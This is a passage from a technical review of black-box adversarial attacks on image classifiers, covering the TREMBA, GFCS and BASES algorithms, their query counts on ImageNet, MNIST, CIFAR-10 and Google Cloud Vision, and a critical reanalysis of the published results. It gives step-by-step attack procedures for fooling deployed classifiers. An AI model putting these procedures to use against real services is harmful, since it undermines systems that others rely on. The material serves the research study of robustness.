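where F_k is the surrogate's raw score for class k and y is the correct class. This is the margin loss with a floor at −κ. If κ were 0, the generator would gain nothing more from an image once the surrogate mislabelled it, and many perturbations would end just past the surrogate's decision boundary. The victim model's boundary lies somewhere slightly different, so these perturbations would often fail to transfer. A larger κ rewards the generator for going further. Huang and Zhang set it to 200, so the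 reward continues until a wrong class leads by 200, and they report that any large value works well.

### Searching the code with queries

The attack on a single image then has four steps:

1. Calculate the code z = E(x) and send the image with the decoded perturbation to the victim model. If the label is wrong, the attack has succeeded with one query.
2. Otherwise draw b random patterns u_1, …, u_b, each with as many numbers as the code. Decode z + σu_i for each pattern, query the victim model with the result, and record the margin loss L_i.
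3. Update the code: z ← z − (η / bσ) Σ_i L_i u_i.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the victim model gives a wrong label or the attack reaches the query limit.

The paper writes the update with the term ∇_z log N(ν_i | z, σ²), where ν_i = z + σu_i is a random point near the code. This gradient equals (ν_i − z)/σ², or u_i/σ, which gives the formula in step 3. The step size is η. Apart from added momentum and a step size that shrinks over time, the update is NES applied to the code instead of the pixels.

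TREMBA avoids class drift because it uses the margin loss. Huang and Zhang used b = 20, so each update takes at least 20 queries.

### Why a short code isn't enough

Twenty random patterns give a better estimate of the gradient for the code, which has 1,568 entries, than of the gradient for the pixels, which has 150,528. If the loss is nearly linear around the current point, the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is typically about √(b/d) for b patterns in d dimensions. Here that is 0.11 for the code and 0.01 for the pixels.

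But a short code also rules out most perturbations. If its 1,568 directions were random, the smallest perturbation it could produce that fools the victim model would be about √(150,528 / 1,568) = 9.8 times as large as the smallest one overall, according to a 2016 result by Fawzi and colleagues. This would cancel the gain in accuracy. The code saves queries only if its directions are far better at fooling the victim model than random ones, which depends on what the generator learned from the surrogates.

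The experiments support this. AutoZOOM also searches a learned code, but its network is trained only to reconstruct images. On the ImageNet classifier VGG19, it averaged 5,184 queries, compared with 924 for NES on the pixels. When Huang and Zhang shrank AutoZOOM's code to 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 numbers, its fooling rate fell from 94% to 64% and its average query count rose to 19,684.

They also resized the search space of Trans-P-RGF, a competing attack that uses surrogate gradients, to match TREMBA's. Its average query count rose on three victim models and fell on the fourth, DenseNet-121, from 806 to 610. That drop came from fewer failures, since the average over successful attacks stayed at about 400. The test shows that a small search space doesn't save queries by itself. They didn't vary the size of TREMBA's own code, so the test doesn't show how much the size contributes once the generator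 has learned useful directions.

Part of TREMBA's saving in queries comes from a good starting point. Trans-NES starts from a perturbation that PGD found on the surrogates, then searches the pixels with NES. On VGG19, NES needed 924 queries, Trans-NES 441 and TREMBA 88, so Trans-NES achieved 58% of TREMBA's saving over NES. On MobileNetV2, the counts were 872, 733 and 61, and Trans-NES achieved only 17% of the saving. TREMBA's first perturbation may transfer better than PGD's, so the remaining saving could come from either its starting point or its search.

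### Untargeted attacks on ImageNet

Huang and Zhang combined VGG16, ResNet-18, SqueezeNet and GoogLeNet to form the surrogate. They used 49,000 images for training and 1,000 for testing, with ε = 0.03125 and a limit of 50,000 queries. Roughly 700 test images probably remained for each victim model after they excluded those it misclassified, since fooling rates such as 99.86% fit one failure in about 700.

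One of the main rivals is P-RGF, which estimates the gradient from random patterns tilted towards the surrogate's gradient. Mahmood and colleagues give the formula for each pattern as

u_i = √λ · v + √(1 − λ) · r_i.

Here v is the surrogate's gradient scaled to length 1, and r_i is a random direction at right angles to v. The attack first estimates how similar the surrogate's gradient is to the victim model's and sets λ accordingly. Trans-P-RGF does the same but starts from a transferred PGD perturbation, as Trans-NES does.

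The table lists the published average query counts for untargeted attacks. Every fooling rate was above 99%, and TREMBA's was 100% on all four victim models.

| Attack | VGG19 | ResNet-34 | DenseNet-121 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 924 | 1,255 | 1,235 | 872 |
| P-RGF | 277 | 635 | 709 | 730 |
| Trans-P-RGF | 130 | 371 | 806 | 522 |
| TREMBA | 88 | 183 | 172 | 61 |

Trans-P-RGF comes closest to TREMBA on VGG19, which is very similar to VGG16, one of the surrogates. TREMBA's lead is much larger on DenseNet-121 and MobileNetV2, which have no such similar surrogate. This fits Huang and Zhang's argument that a surrogate's gradient is local and can be misleading, while the generator learns patterns that work on many images and models.

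A few failures distort the comparison on DenseNet-121. With about 700 images, each failure adds roughly 70 queries to the average, nearly as many as TREMBA's average on VGG19. Trans-P-RGF failed on 0.82% of the DenseNet-121 images, and these failures account for about half of its average of 806 queries.

The common setting of b = 20 also favoured TREMBA there. Of the settings tested, Trans-P-RGF did best with b = 50, using 427 queries, and TREMBA did best with b = 10, using 150. At these settings, Trans-P-RGF needed 2.8 times as many queries as TREMBA, compared with 4.7 times at b = 20.

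NES is also a weak representative of attacks without a surrogate model. CombOpt, the paper's name for the Parsimonious Attack, needed only 499 to 569 queries on the four classifiers. TREMBA used 2.7 to 8.6 times fewer queries than CombOpt and 7 to 14 times fewer than NES.

### The price of choosing the wrong label

In the main targeted test, the attacker had to make the victim model label every image as a tench, a freshwater fish. The generator for this attack learned to raise the score for tench, and its perturbations contained patterns resembling fish scales.

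| Victim model | NES, untargeted | NES, targeted | Ratio | TREMBA, untargeted | TREMBA, targeted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 924 | 12,283 | 13.3 | 88 | 853 | 9.7 |
| ResNet-34 | 1,255 | 14,418 | 11.5 | 183 | 1,206 | 6.6 |
| DenseNet-121 | 1,235 | 12,538 | 10.2 | 172 | 1,124 | 6.5 |
| MobileNetV2 | 872 | 10,276 | 11.8 | 61 | 1,210 | 19.8 |

The published averages understate how many queries TREMBA's targeted attacks needed. TREMBA failed on 0.8% to 3.6% of the images, but the adjustment formula leaves out these failures because TREMBA had the highest fooling rate in each comparison. If each failure counts as 50,000 queries, the averages rise to about 1,600, 3,000, 1,900 and 1,600, and the ratios become 18, 16, 11 and 27.

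Accepting any wrong label saves most of the queries by either calculation. This is partly because of the number of classes and partly because tench is usually a distant target. Tariolle and Yger's tests showed that aiming at the nearest wrong class can work almost as well as accepting any wrong class. Huang and Zhang also tried five other targets, including black swan and night snake, and TREMBA outperformed the other methods at almost every query level. All six targets were animals, so the results don't show how hard it is to make a classifier label an image as an object such as a teapot.

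### A higher perturbation limit

Raising ε from 0.03125 to 0.05 cut TREMBA's untargeted averages by 85% to 91%, while those for NES fell by only 27% to 32%.

| Victim model | NES, ε = 0.03125 | NES, ε = 0.05 | TREMBA, ε = 0.03125 | TREMBA, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 924 | 651 | 88 | 8 |
| ResNet-34 | 1,255 | 850 | 183 | 27 |
| DenseNet-121 | 1,235 | 840 | 172 | 19 |
| MobileNetV2 | 872 | 640 | 61 | 8 |

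An average of 8 queries is fewer than one update requires. If the first perturbation fails, the attack needs at least 20 more queries, so on VGG19 and MobileNetV2 the first perturbation must have fooled the classifier on more than 60% of the images. For these images, TREMBA was a pure transfer attack that used one query to confirm the result. NES starts from the unaltered image, so it needs several updates even when the decision boundary is close.

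The ratio of NES's query count to TREMBA's on VGG19 therefore rose from about 10 to about 80, although neither method changed. The targeted averages fell less, to 285, 443, 224 and 422, so the ratio of targeted to untargeted queries also rose. At ε = 0.05, a targeted TREMBA attack took 12 to 53 times as many queries as an untargeted one.

### MNIST and the number of classes

Huang and Zhang also ran untargeted attacks on three MNIST classifiers, with ε = 0.2. NES averaged 4,380 queries on ConvNet1 and 5,428 on ConvNet2, both small convolutional networks. Its highest average on ImageNet was 1,255, although ε was less than a sixth as large there. This looks like evidence that classifiers with ten classes are much harder to attack than those with 1,000.

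The third MNIST classifier, FCNet, undermines that reading. NES needed an average of 1,183 queries to fool this network, which has no convolutions, about the same as for ResNet-34 on ImageNet. FCNet and ConvNet1 classify the same images into the same ten classes, so the type of network alone can change the count almost fourfold.

The images differ too. Most pixels in an MNIST image are pure black, so an attacker can only brighten them. Even a change of 0.2 leaves a white stroke much brighter than the background, whereas a small perturbation can alter the fine textures in photographs.

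For MNIST, TREMBA's code has only 98 numbers. Huang and Zhang trained the generator on a single surrogate with the same architecture as ConvNet1. The attack needed 1,064 queries on ConvNet1 (98% fooling rate), 1,359 on ConvNet2 (93%) and 470 on FCNet (nearly 100%). It used fewer queries than every other attack compared on all three networks, although Trans-NES fooled slightly more images on ConvNet1 and FCNet.

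P-RGF, which uses the surrogate's gradient, fooled ConvNet1 on only 69% of the images, compared with 98% for NES, which uses no surrogate. P-RGF did worse even though the surrogate's architecture matched ConvNet1's.

### Defended models

To attack adversarially trained models, Huang and Zhang trained the generator on a surrogate with a similar defence. On CIFAR-10, the surrogate and the victim were both trained on adversarial examples generated by PGD. On ImageNet, both came from a project that combined adversarial training with layers that filter noise from the network's features. The perturbation limit was 0.03125 in both tests.

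| Attack | CIFAR-10, fooling rate | CIFAR-10, average queries | ImageNet, fooling rate | ImageNet, average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 32.2% | 24,521 | 29.7% | 26,526 |
| P-RGF | 22.4% | 25,818 | 32.5% | 17,926 |
| AutoZOOM | 33.7% | 14,870 | 38.8% | 14,605 |
| TREMBA | 42.7% | 2,528 | 49.6% | 5,985 |
| TREMBA, optimised start | 41.6% | 4,994 | 50.4% | 4,771 |

In the last version, the attacker improves the starting code by gradient descent on the surrogate before sending any queries. This helped on ImageNet but not on CIFAR-10.

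TREMBA fooled the victim model on about ten percentage points more images than its best rival, the clearest gain in the table. Its lead over AutoZOOM in query count on CIFAR-10 shrinks from 83% to 15% when every failure is counted as 50,000 queries. The lead shrinks similarly on ImageNet.

The defended surrogate may have mattered a great deal. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) ran TREMBA with ordinary surrogates and half the perturbation limit. It fooled an undefended ResNet-50 on 89.6% of images but an adversarially trained one on only 3.6%.

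### Ten images on Google Cloud Vision

Huang and Zhang's ten-image test on Google's service used ε = 0.05 and a limit of 500 queries. The adjustment formula penalizes each rival method according to how many fewer images it succeeds on than TREMBA, so the mean query counts over successes can be calculated from the published averages.

| Attack | Images fooled | Published average | Mean over successes (calculated) |
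|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 7 | 245 | about 172 |
| AutoZOOM | 2 | 410 | about 95 |
| Trans-NES | 7 | 114 | about 4 |
| P-RGF | 5 | 324 | about 183 |
| Trans-P-RGF | 6 | 167 | 1 |
| TREMBA | 9 | 8 | 8 |

Trans-P-RGF fooled six images, each with its first query. Almost all of its published average of 167 queries comes from the penalty for fooling three fewer images than TREMBA. Both attacks with a transferred PGD start needed fewer queries than TREMBA on the images they fooled.

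TREMBA's nine successes took about 72 queries in total. If Huang and Zhang used 20 queries per update here as well, at most three of the nine images needed an update, and at least six changed label on the first query. The test is therefore mainly evidence that the generator's perturbations transfer to a commercial service, and it reveals little about how well the search works.

The test on ten images shows that such an attack was possible in 2019, but it is too small to rank TREMBA, with nine successes, above NES and Trans-NES, with seven each. TREMBA's lead over AutoZOOM, which succeeded on two images, is much less likely to be due to chance.

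The success criterion was also lenient, because any change of the top label counted. TREMBA made the service label a photograph of a shark "green", which is clearly wrong. Trans-NES also changed the top label for the same photograph, but Huang and Zhang found it hard to say that the service's labels were wrong overall.

### One generator per target class

Training a separate generator for each target class takes a lot of computation. Huang and Zhang's training went through 49,000 images 500 times, which is 24.5 million training examples for one generator. An attacker who wants to be able to choose any of ImageNet's 1,000 classes would need about 24.5 billion. The ratios between targeted and untargeted query counts don't include this computation.

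Huang and Zhang suggested a single generator that takes the target class as an input, and later researchers built such generators for transfer attacks. *Rethinking Target Label Conditioning in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes an early generator that receives only the class label and a later one that receives a description from CLIP, which also conveys how the classes are related. *Dual-Flow* (2025) uses CLIP's encoding of the phrase "a photo of a" followed by the class name.

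According to *Towards Cross-Domain Multi-Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025), generators that depend on class labels can each handle only a limited number of classes, and existing multi-target attacks overfit to the classes they were trained on. The paper's method replaces the label with a picture of the target, so the attacker can aim at classes that were not in the generator's training data.

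## GFCS: following a surrogate model's gradients

Before using TREMBA, an attacker has to train a generator. In *Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy* (2022), Lord, Mueller and Bertinetto showed that an attacker can skip this step. Their attack, GFCS, is a simple algorithm that takes gradients from an ordinary pretrained surrogate model and tries them directly on the victim model. It succeeds on nearly every image within a few queries.

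### The algorithm

GFCS stands for "Gradient First, Coimage Second". The attacker has one or more surrogate models, starts from the unaltered image and repeats these steps:

1. Pick at random a surrogate model not yet tried on the current image. Calculate the gradient of its margin loss and scale it to length 1.
2. Move the image a fixed distance against this gradient and query the victim model. If the victim model's margin doesn't fall, try the same distance in the opposite direction.
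3. If either move lowers the margin, keep it and go back to step 1 with all the surrogates available again.
4. If no surrogate's gradient helps, try random combinations of a surrogate's class-score gradients until one lowers the margin. Then go back to step 1.

If a move takes the perturbation over the ℓ2 limit, the attacker shrinks the perturbation to fit. The attack ends when the victim model gives a wrong label or the attacker reaches the query limit. Each direction requires one or two queries, as in SimBA.

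The margin always compares the correct class with the victim model's highest-scoring wrong class, even when the attacker calculates the gradient on a surrogate. Suppose the victim model's second choice for a foxhound photograph is "wolfhound" and the surrogate's is "beagle". The attacker uses the surrogate's gradient of the margin between foxhound and wolfhound, because wolfhound is the wrong class closest to overtaking foxhound on the victim model.

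### Random directions in at most 1,000 dimensions

The fallback in step 4 comes from Tashiro, Song and Ermon, in *Diversity Can Be Transferred* (2020), who call it output-diversified sampling (ODS). The attacker draws a random weight w_k between −1 and 1 for each class and calculates, on the surrogate,

q = ∇(Σ_k w_k f_k(x)) / ‖∇(Σ_k w_k f_k(x))‖₂.

A small step along q raises the weighted sum of the surrogate's scores as fast as possible. The margin gradient is a special case, with a weight of 1 for one class, −1 for another and 0 for the rest.

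The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so every q is a combination of the same K gradients, one for each class. These span at most K dimensions, which on ImageNet means at most 1,000 of the 268,203 dimensions in an Inception-v3 image. A small change in the remaining dimensions has almost no effect on the surrogate's scores. The space spanned by the class gradients is the "coimage" in the attack's name.

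Suppose the victim model's margin gradient lies entirely in this space, and the surrogate's class gradients have equal length and are perpendicular to each other. A random q would then typically have a cosine of about 0.03 with the victim's gradient, compared with 0.002 for a random pixel pattern. The real advantage is smaller because the two networks' gradients are only partly aligned.

This space grows with the number of classes, so extra classes make this part of the search harder for the attacker. For CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the space has at most ten dimensions.

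Tashiro and colleagues tested the directions on a ResNet-50, with VGG19 as the surrogate. The victim model's scores varied about ten times as much between ODS samples as between samples with random pixel noise. Untrained surrogates gave no such benefit, so the useful directions come from what the surrogate has learned. In a separate test with four surrogates, replacing SimBA's usual wave-like patterns with ODS directions cut its average query count from 909 to 242.

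### Untargeted results with one surrogate

Lord and colleagues attacked VGG-16, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 with a limit of 10,000 queries, using 2,000 correctly labelled ImageNet photographs for each network. The ℓ2 limit was √(0.001·d), where d is the number of values in the image. This gives 12.3 for a 224 × 224 image and 16.4 for a 299 × 299 one.

This limit allows every perturbation that TREMBA could make at ε = 0.03125, and many others. TREMBA's published averages also come from four surrogates and different victim models, so comparing them with GFCS's medians gives little evidence of which attack is better.

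The table gives the median query count and the fooling rate for each attack, with ResNet-152 as the only surrogate.

| Attack | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GFCS | 6 (99.90%) | 4 (99.85%) | 18 (98.60%) |
| LeBA | 8 (100%) | code crashed | 27 (99.45%) |
| SimBA++ | 30 (100%) | 5 (100%) | 59 (99.4%) |
| SimBA-ODS, larger steps | 15 (99.65%) | 11 (99.90%) | 36 (98.50%) |
| ODS-RGF | 44 (99.95%) | 33 (100%) | 77 (99.95%) |
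| P-RGF, original settings | 128 (99.95%) | 62 (100%) | 282 (99.25%) |
| P-RGF, ODS-RGF's settings | 48 (99.90%) | 16 (99.95%) | 90 (99.00%) |

SimBA-ODS uses only the random class-score directions, while ODS-RGF uses them to estimate a gradient. SimBA++ is LeBA without the adjustment of the surrogate.

GFCS has the lowest median query count on all three classifiers, although its lead over SimBA++ on ResNet-50 is within the margin of error. It is less reliable than ODS-RGF on Inception-v3, where it failed on 28 of the 2,000 images and ODS-RGF failed on one. If each failure counts as 10,000 queries, those 28 images add 140 queries to GFCS's failure-adjusted mean. Lord and colleagues trace these failures to the fallback and suggest that ODS-RGF could replace it.

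Without the fallback, the fooling rate drops to 58.55% on VGG-16, 75.90% on ResNet-50 and 38.25% on Inception-v3. An attacker with a single surrogate gets stuck once its gradient stops helping, because recomputing the gradient at the same image gives the same result. GFCS's medians on VGG-16 and ResNet-50 stay at 6 and 4, since more than half of the images never need the fallback. These medians therefore reflect how well the surrogate's gradient works, not the effect of the fallback.

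Images that need the fallback take far more queries, typically about ten times as many for the random directions as for the gradients. In an earlier paper, *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019) attacked Inception-v3 with a ResNet-152 surrogate and found that the two models' gradients agreed less and less as the attack went on. This helps explain why a gradient that works at first can stop helping.

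Using more surrogates reduces the problem. With VGG-19, ResNet-34, DenseNet-121 and MobileNetV2 as surrogates, GFCS without the fallback fooled 98.65%, 96.50% and 80.20% of images on the three classifiers. When GFCS kept the fallback, the additional surrogates lowered its median query count on Inception-v3 from 18 to 9.

Lord and colleagues also attacked an adversarially trained Inception-v3. GFCS again needed the fewest queries, but the training had used only single-step attacks, and the network was already known to be weak against multi-step ones.

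### How settings change a rival's query count

The two P-RGF rows in the table describe the same attack with different settings. Cheng and colleagues, who introduced P-RGF, used 50 random patterns per gradient estimate and a step length of 2. When Lord and colleagues used ODS-RGF's settings of 10 patterns and a step length of 0.5, P-RGF's median on VGG-16 fell from 128 queries to 48.

Fewer patterns make each step cheaper and also lead P-RGF to trust the surrogate more. If α is the cosine between the surrogate's gradient and the victim model's, and the attacker uses b patterns, P-RGF follows the surrogate's gradient without sampling whenever

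α² ≥ (2b − 1) / (d + 2b − 2).

For a 224 × 224 image, this requires a cosine of at least 0.026 when there are 50 patterns and 0.011 when there are 10. The attacker has to estimate α from a few queries, so the switch is less exact in practice.

The number of queries each step needs also limits how low the total can go. ODS-RGF's medians of 44, 33 and 77 are all multiples of 11, which is consistent with each step using ten queries for the patterns and one more. GFCS can take a step with a single query, so part of its advantage comes from not estimating a gradient.

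Lord and colleagues conclude that most of ODS-RGF's apparent advantage over P-RGF came from its settings. With the same settings, P-RGF does much better on ResNet-50 and slightly worse on the other two classifiers. Tashiro and colleagues had reported a larger difference on a ResNet-50, where ODS-RGF averaged 133 queries and P-RGF averaged 211. They list 10 patterns and a step length of 0.5 for that test, so settings may not explain the whole difference. They used a different surrogate and only 300 images.

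The original P-RGF paper reports an average of 331 queries over successful attacks on VGG-16, with the same surrogate, perturbation limit and query limit as the GFCS tests. Published counts for P-RGF on VGG-16 therefore include 331, 128 and 48 queries, depending on which average is used and on the settings. As noted earlier, changing the step length of SimBA-ODS had an even larger effect, reducing its count from 117 queries to 15.

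### Targeted attacks

For targeted attacks, Lord and colleagues replaced the margin loss with the log probability of the target class. They attacked 1,000 ImageNet images using four surrogates, drawing each target at random from the wrong classes. GFCS performed much better than SimBA-ODS, the only other attack in this test.

In the targeted tests, GFCS needed the random directions at least once for more than half of the images. In the untargeted tests with the same four surrogates, the gradients alone had been enough for at least 80% of images. A surrogate's gradients are evidently less reliable for reaching a randomly chosen class than for reaching the nearest wrong one.

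A simpler combination of transfer and queries can also work well. Suya and colleagues prepared targeted perturbations on four surrogates and ran Square Attack only on the images where these failed to transfer. Using Tashiro and colleagues' test design, they needed 117 queries on average, compared with 1,242 for ODS-RGF and 2,317 for Square Attack alone. This supports Lord and colleagues' view that earlier attacks had relied too little on transfer.

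Lord and colleagues didn't compare GFCS with TREMBA, because TREMBA is designed for the ℓ∞ norm. Cai, Song and colleagues later ran both attacks with an ℓ∞ limit in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022).

### Similar networks or many classes?

Lord and colleagues attribute the low query counts to similarity between networks. They assume that networks trained for the same task learn similar functions, so a direction that fools one will usually help to fool another. GFCS gets all its directions from surrogates, and they treat its success as evidence for this assumption.

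The surrogate's advantage comes largely from information about the particular image. Lord and colleagues tested whether it could instead come from a set of weak directions that networks share and that are the same for every image. They collected gradients from many images, extracted the main directions and ran SimBA along them. This did no better than SimBA's usual wave-like patterns and far worse than GFCS.

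*Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024), a survey, lists similar features, similar weights and similar decision boundaries as competing explanations of why attacks transfer between models, but cites evidence that the weights of different ImageNet models are not alike. Networks can also agree on the labels of ordinary photographs while their gradients differ. GFCS requires only that the two models' gradients agree enough for a step based on the surrogate's gradient to lower the victim model's margin.

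In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) distinguish what a network computes from how it represents an image internally. They prove that if two networks compute the same function, any change to the image affects their outputs equally, even if their internal representations differ. They also trained ten ResNet-18 networks, differing only in random seed, on CIFAR-10. Perturbations of the image transferred well between the networks, but perturbations of their internal layers mostly didn't. Networks with different architectures would have been a harder test.

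Measures of internal similarity have given mixed results. Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, found that pretrained convolutional networks had an average similarity of only 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1. For some attacks, a model could predict transfer success with over 90% accuracy, but the results varied between subsets of the data.

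Cai and colleagues write that an untargeted attack "is not challenging", cite the GFCS paper by Lord and colleagues, and then add "especially when the number of classes is large". Lord and colleagues don't claim anywhere that a large number of classes makes untargeted attacks easy. The citation comes before the words about classes, so Cai and colleagues may have meant it to support only the first part of the sentence.

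In the GFCS paper's only comparison between datasets, Lord and colleagues found CIFAR-10 easier to attack than ImageNet, which has far more classes. On CIFAR-10, they attacked a ResNet-110 with the much smaller ResNet-20 as the surrogate, and all the attacks fooled the classifier on every image, well within the query limit. This doesn't show that fewer classes help an attacker, because the images were also much smaller and the surrogate came from the same family as the victim model.

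The two explanations concern different parts of the attack. Let r be the distance from the image to the nearest decision boundary, s the step length, and θ the angle between the surrogate's gradient and the victim model's. If the boundary is nearly flat and the gradients barely change along the way, each step brings the image s · cos θ closer to the boundary. The attack then needs about

r / (s · cos θ)

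steps. With r = 1.2, s = 2 and cos θ = 0.1, that is six steps. If extra classes bring the boundary twice as close, the attack needs three. If a more similar surrogate doubles the cosine, it also needs three.

Both explanations can be true at once, because a close boundary would help an attacker without a surrogate, and a similar surrogate would help against a classifier with only two classes. The GFCS experiments give strong evidence that surrogates help, but they don't isolate the effect of the number of classes. Merging ImageNet labels in the victim model's output would isolate it, because this would reduce the number of classes while leaving the surrogate as similar to the victim as before.

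### Access to both scores and surrogates

GFCS requires the victim model's class scores and a surrogate trained for a similar task. Lord and colleagues say it is controversial whether a real attacker would have both, and they take no position. They are interested in analysing networks, and they argue that researchers who study this setting should know how easy it is.

All the ImageNet surrogates in the GFCS experiments came from the same public collection as the victim models. An attacker targeting a private service may not know which available model is most similar to the victim, and *Defense That Attacks* warns against assuming that the architectures match.

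A surrogate can help even when it was trained on classes other than those of the attacked images. Tashiro and colleagues trained five ResNet-18 networks on 100 ImageNet classes that didn't appear in their test, then used them to guide a label-only attack. After 10,000 queries, the median ℓ2 size of the perturbation was 0.98, compared with 4.30 without surrogates and 0.57 with four standard ImageNet surrogates. However, the surrogates' training images came from the same collection as the test images, and an attacker on a private service might not have such similar data.

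## BASES: reweighting an ensemble of surrogate models

GFCS calculates each step on a single surrogate model. BASES (Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search), which Cai and colleagues published in 2022, optimises one perturbation against 20 surrogates at once, then uses the victim model's scores to adjust each surrogate's weight. In untargeted attacks on ImageNet classifiers, it needs an average of 1.2 queries, so most attacks end after the first query.

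### Two nested searches

The inner search takes place entirely on the attacker's computer. Each of the N surrogates has a weight w_i, and the weights add up to 1. The attacker looks for a perturbation δ within the limit that minimises the weighted sum

Σ_i w_i L_i(x + δ),

where L_i is the margin loss on surrogate i. Cai and colleagues use ten steps of PGD:

δ ← clip_ε { δ − λ · sign(∇ Σ_i w_i L_i(x + δ)) }.

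With ε = 16 on the 0–255 scale, the step size λ is 4.8, so a pixel value reaches its limit after four steps in the same direction. The attacker controls this procedure, which BASES calls the perturbation machine, through 20 weights instead of 150,528 pixel values.

The outer search sets the weights, and this is the part that uses queries:

1. Give every surrogate the weight 1/N, run the perturbation machine and send the result to the victim model. If the label is wrong, the attack has succeeded with one query.
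2. Otherwise pick one surrogate. Make one set of weights in which its weight is higher by η and another in which it is lower by η, and rescale both sets so that they add up to 1.
3. Run the perturbation machine with each set and query the victim model with both results.
4. Keep the set that gives the victim model the lower loss, and return to step 2 with another surrogate.

The attack stops at the first wrong label or after 50 queries. With 20 surrogates, every weight starts at 0.05 and η is 0.005, so the chosen weight becomes about 0.0547 or 0.0452 after rescaling. Cai and colleagues' first version kept the old weights if neither change helped, but the final version chooses only between the two changed sets.

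### How much the reweighting contributes

Fifty queries allow little reweighting. After the first query, a full pass through 20 surrogates takes 40 more. If the attacker goes through them in order, most weights change once and a few change twice, so before rescaling they all stay between 0.04 and 0.06. Cai and colleagues tried values of η from 0.001 to 0.02 in a targeted test on 100 images and found little difference between them. With the smallest value, one change alters a weight by only 2%.

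Even a small change in the weights given to the surrogates can alter the perturbation, because PGD uses only the sign of the combined gradient at each pixel value, and that sign can flip where the surrogates' gradients nearly cancel. The attacker therefore tries a series of strong perturbations that differ mainly where those gradients have opposite signs.

Each run of the perturbation machine also appears to start from the perturbation kept so far, so every weight adjustment adds ten more steps on the surrogates. Some of the gain after the first query could come from those steps. Taking the same steps with equal weights would separate their effect from that of the reweighting.

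A targeted test on DenseNet-121 shows how much BASES helps when its first query fails. That query, a perturbation made with equal weights on the surrogates, reached the target class on 75.5% of images. For the other 24.5%, Cai and colleagues ran Square Attack from the failed perturbation for up to 500 queries, and it reached the target on 33.9% of those images. BASES reached the target on about 98% of the same images within 50 queries. Square Attack used the surrogates only for its starting point, whereas BASES uses all 20 for every query.

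### Untargeted results on ImageNet

Cai and colleagues attacked three classifiers, VGG-19, DenseNet-121 and ResNeXt-50, with an ℓ∞ limit of 16/255. They used 1,000 ImageNet-like images from a 2017 competition, each with a correct label and a target label. BASES was allowed 50 queries per image and the other methods 500. The table gives the average query counts for untargeted attacks. In the table, ODS means a search along Tashiro and colleagues' random class-score directions.

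| Attack | Average queries on the three classifiers | Multiple of BASES's average |
|---|---|---|
| BASES | 1.2 on each | 1 |
| TREMBA | 2.4, 5.9 and 7.5 | 2 to 6 |
| GFCS | 14 to 16 | 12 to 13 |
| ODS | 38 to 54 | 32 to 45 |
| P-RGF | 156 to 166 | 130 to 138 |

BASES fooled VGG-19 on 99.8% of the images, and TREMBA did so on 99.7%. Cai and colleagues describe all five attacks as nearly perfect within 500 queries, so the comparison is mainly about how many queries each one needs.

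The BASES paper reports that, for targeted attacks, BASES needs at least 30 times fewer queries than competing methods. It averaged 3.0 queries on VGG-19 and 1.8 on each of the other two classifiers. For untargeted attacks, it needs only two to six times fewer queries than TREMBA. This difference is smaller partly because every attack needs at least one query, so even an attack that always succeeded on its first query could improve on an average of 2.4 queries by a factor of only 2.4.

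In the targeted comparison, Cai and colleagues also used different targets for TREMBA and BASES. They ran TREMBA on the six target classes for which Huang and Zhang had released generators, and BASES on the target supplied with each image.

### Why TREMBA and GFCS needed more queries

BASES's equal-weight perturbation fools the victim model on over 94% of images, which Cai and colleagues describe as close to TREMBA's first-query success rate. If the first query fails, TREMBA sends 20 perturbed images for each update in Huang and Zhang's standard setting, while BASES sends two.

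Suppose both attacks fail on 6% of images at the first query. With TREMBA's standard setting of 20 queries per update, its average is then at least 1 + 0.06 × 20 = 2.2, however good its search is, while BASES's could be as low as 1.06. If the rerun kept that setting, the first query and a single update for each failed image account for nearly all of TREMBA's average of 2.4 on VGG-19. Updates of ten queries, which worked better in one of Huang and Zhang's tests, would have lowered the minimum to 1.6.

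TREMBA's surrogates also put it at a disadvantage. Its published generator had learned from only four networks, while BASES used 20 surrogates, which included the same families and several closer relatives of the victim models. BASES had VGG-13 and VGG-16 for attacking VGG-19, DenseNet-161 and DenseNet-201 for DenseNet-121, and ResNeXt-101 for ResNeXt-50. TREMBA came closest to BASES on VGG-19, the only victim model with a close relative among TREMBA's surrogates (VGG-16).

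*Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that perturbations transfer better as the attacker adds surrogate models. Cai and colleagues report that BASES with only four surrogates did better than TREMBA in targeted attacks with few queries, but that TREMBA could reach a higher fooling rate with more queries. They did not retrain TREMBA on a larger ensemble because of the computation required.

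The perturbation limit of 16/255 is twice the one in TREMBA's main test. TREMBA's results at two limits showed that a larger limit helps attacks that start with a good perturbation. The larger limit therefore narrows the difference between TREMBA and BASES in untargeted attacks, where both start with a perturbation that usually works.

GFCS had the same 20 surrogates as BASES, so that comparison is fairer. But GFCS starts from the unaltered image and queries the victim model after every step. Cai and colleagues changed the GFCS code from an ℓ2 to an ℓ∞ limit and chose a step size of 0.005 after trying six values. If each step changes a pixel value by that amount, reaching the limit of 0.063 takes about 13 steps. BASES takes ten much larger steps on the surrogates before its first query.

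GFCS's average of 14 to 16 queries may therefore reflect when the attack queries the victim model more than the quality of its gradients. An attacker could first use the same surrogates to prepare a transferred perturbation, then start GFCS from that perturbation.

### Failed attacks and images already misclassified

The published averages count only successful attacks. Cai and colleagues give enough detail to check this for the combination of transfer and Square Attack on DenseNet-121, which fooled 75.5% of images with one query and another 8.3% with an average of 238 queries. The average over these successes is 24.5 queries, which matches the published figure. Counting the full 500 queries for each of the remaining 16.2% of images raises the average to about 101.

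The table applies the same correction to other results. BASES stopped after 50 queries, so it is fair to count each of its failures as 50 queries. The column for 500 shows what its average would be if the attacker had continued to the other attacks' limit of 500 queries without fooling any more images.

| Attack | Goal and victim model | Fooling rate | Mean over successes | Failures charged 50 | Failures charged 500 |
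|---|---|---|---|---|---|
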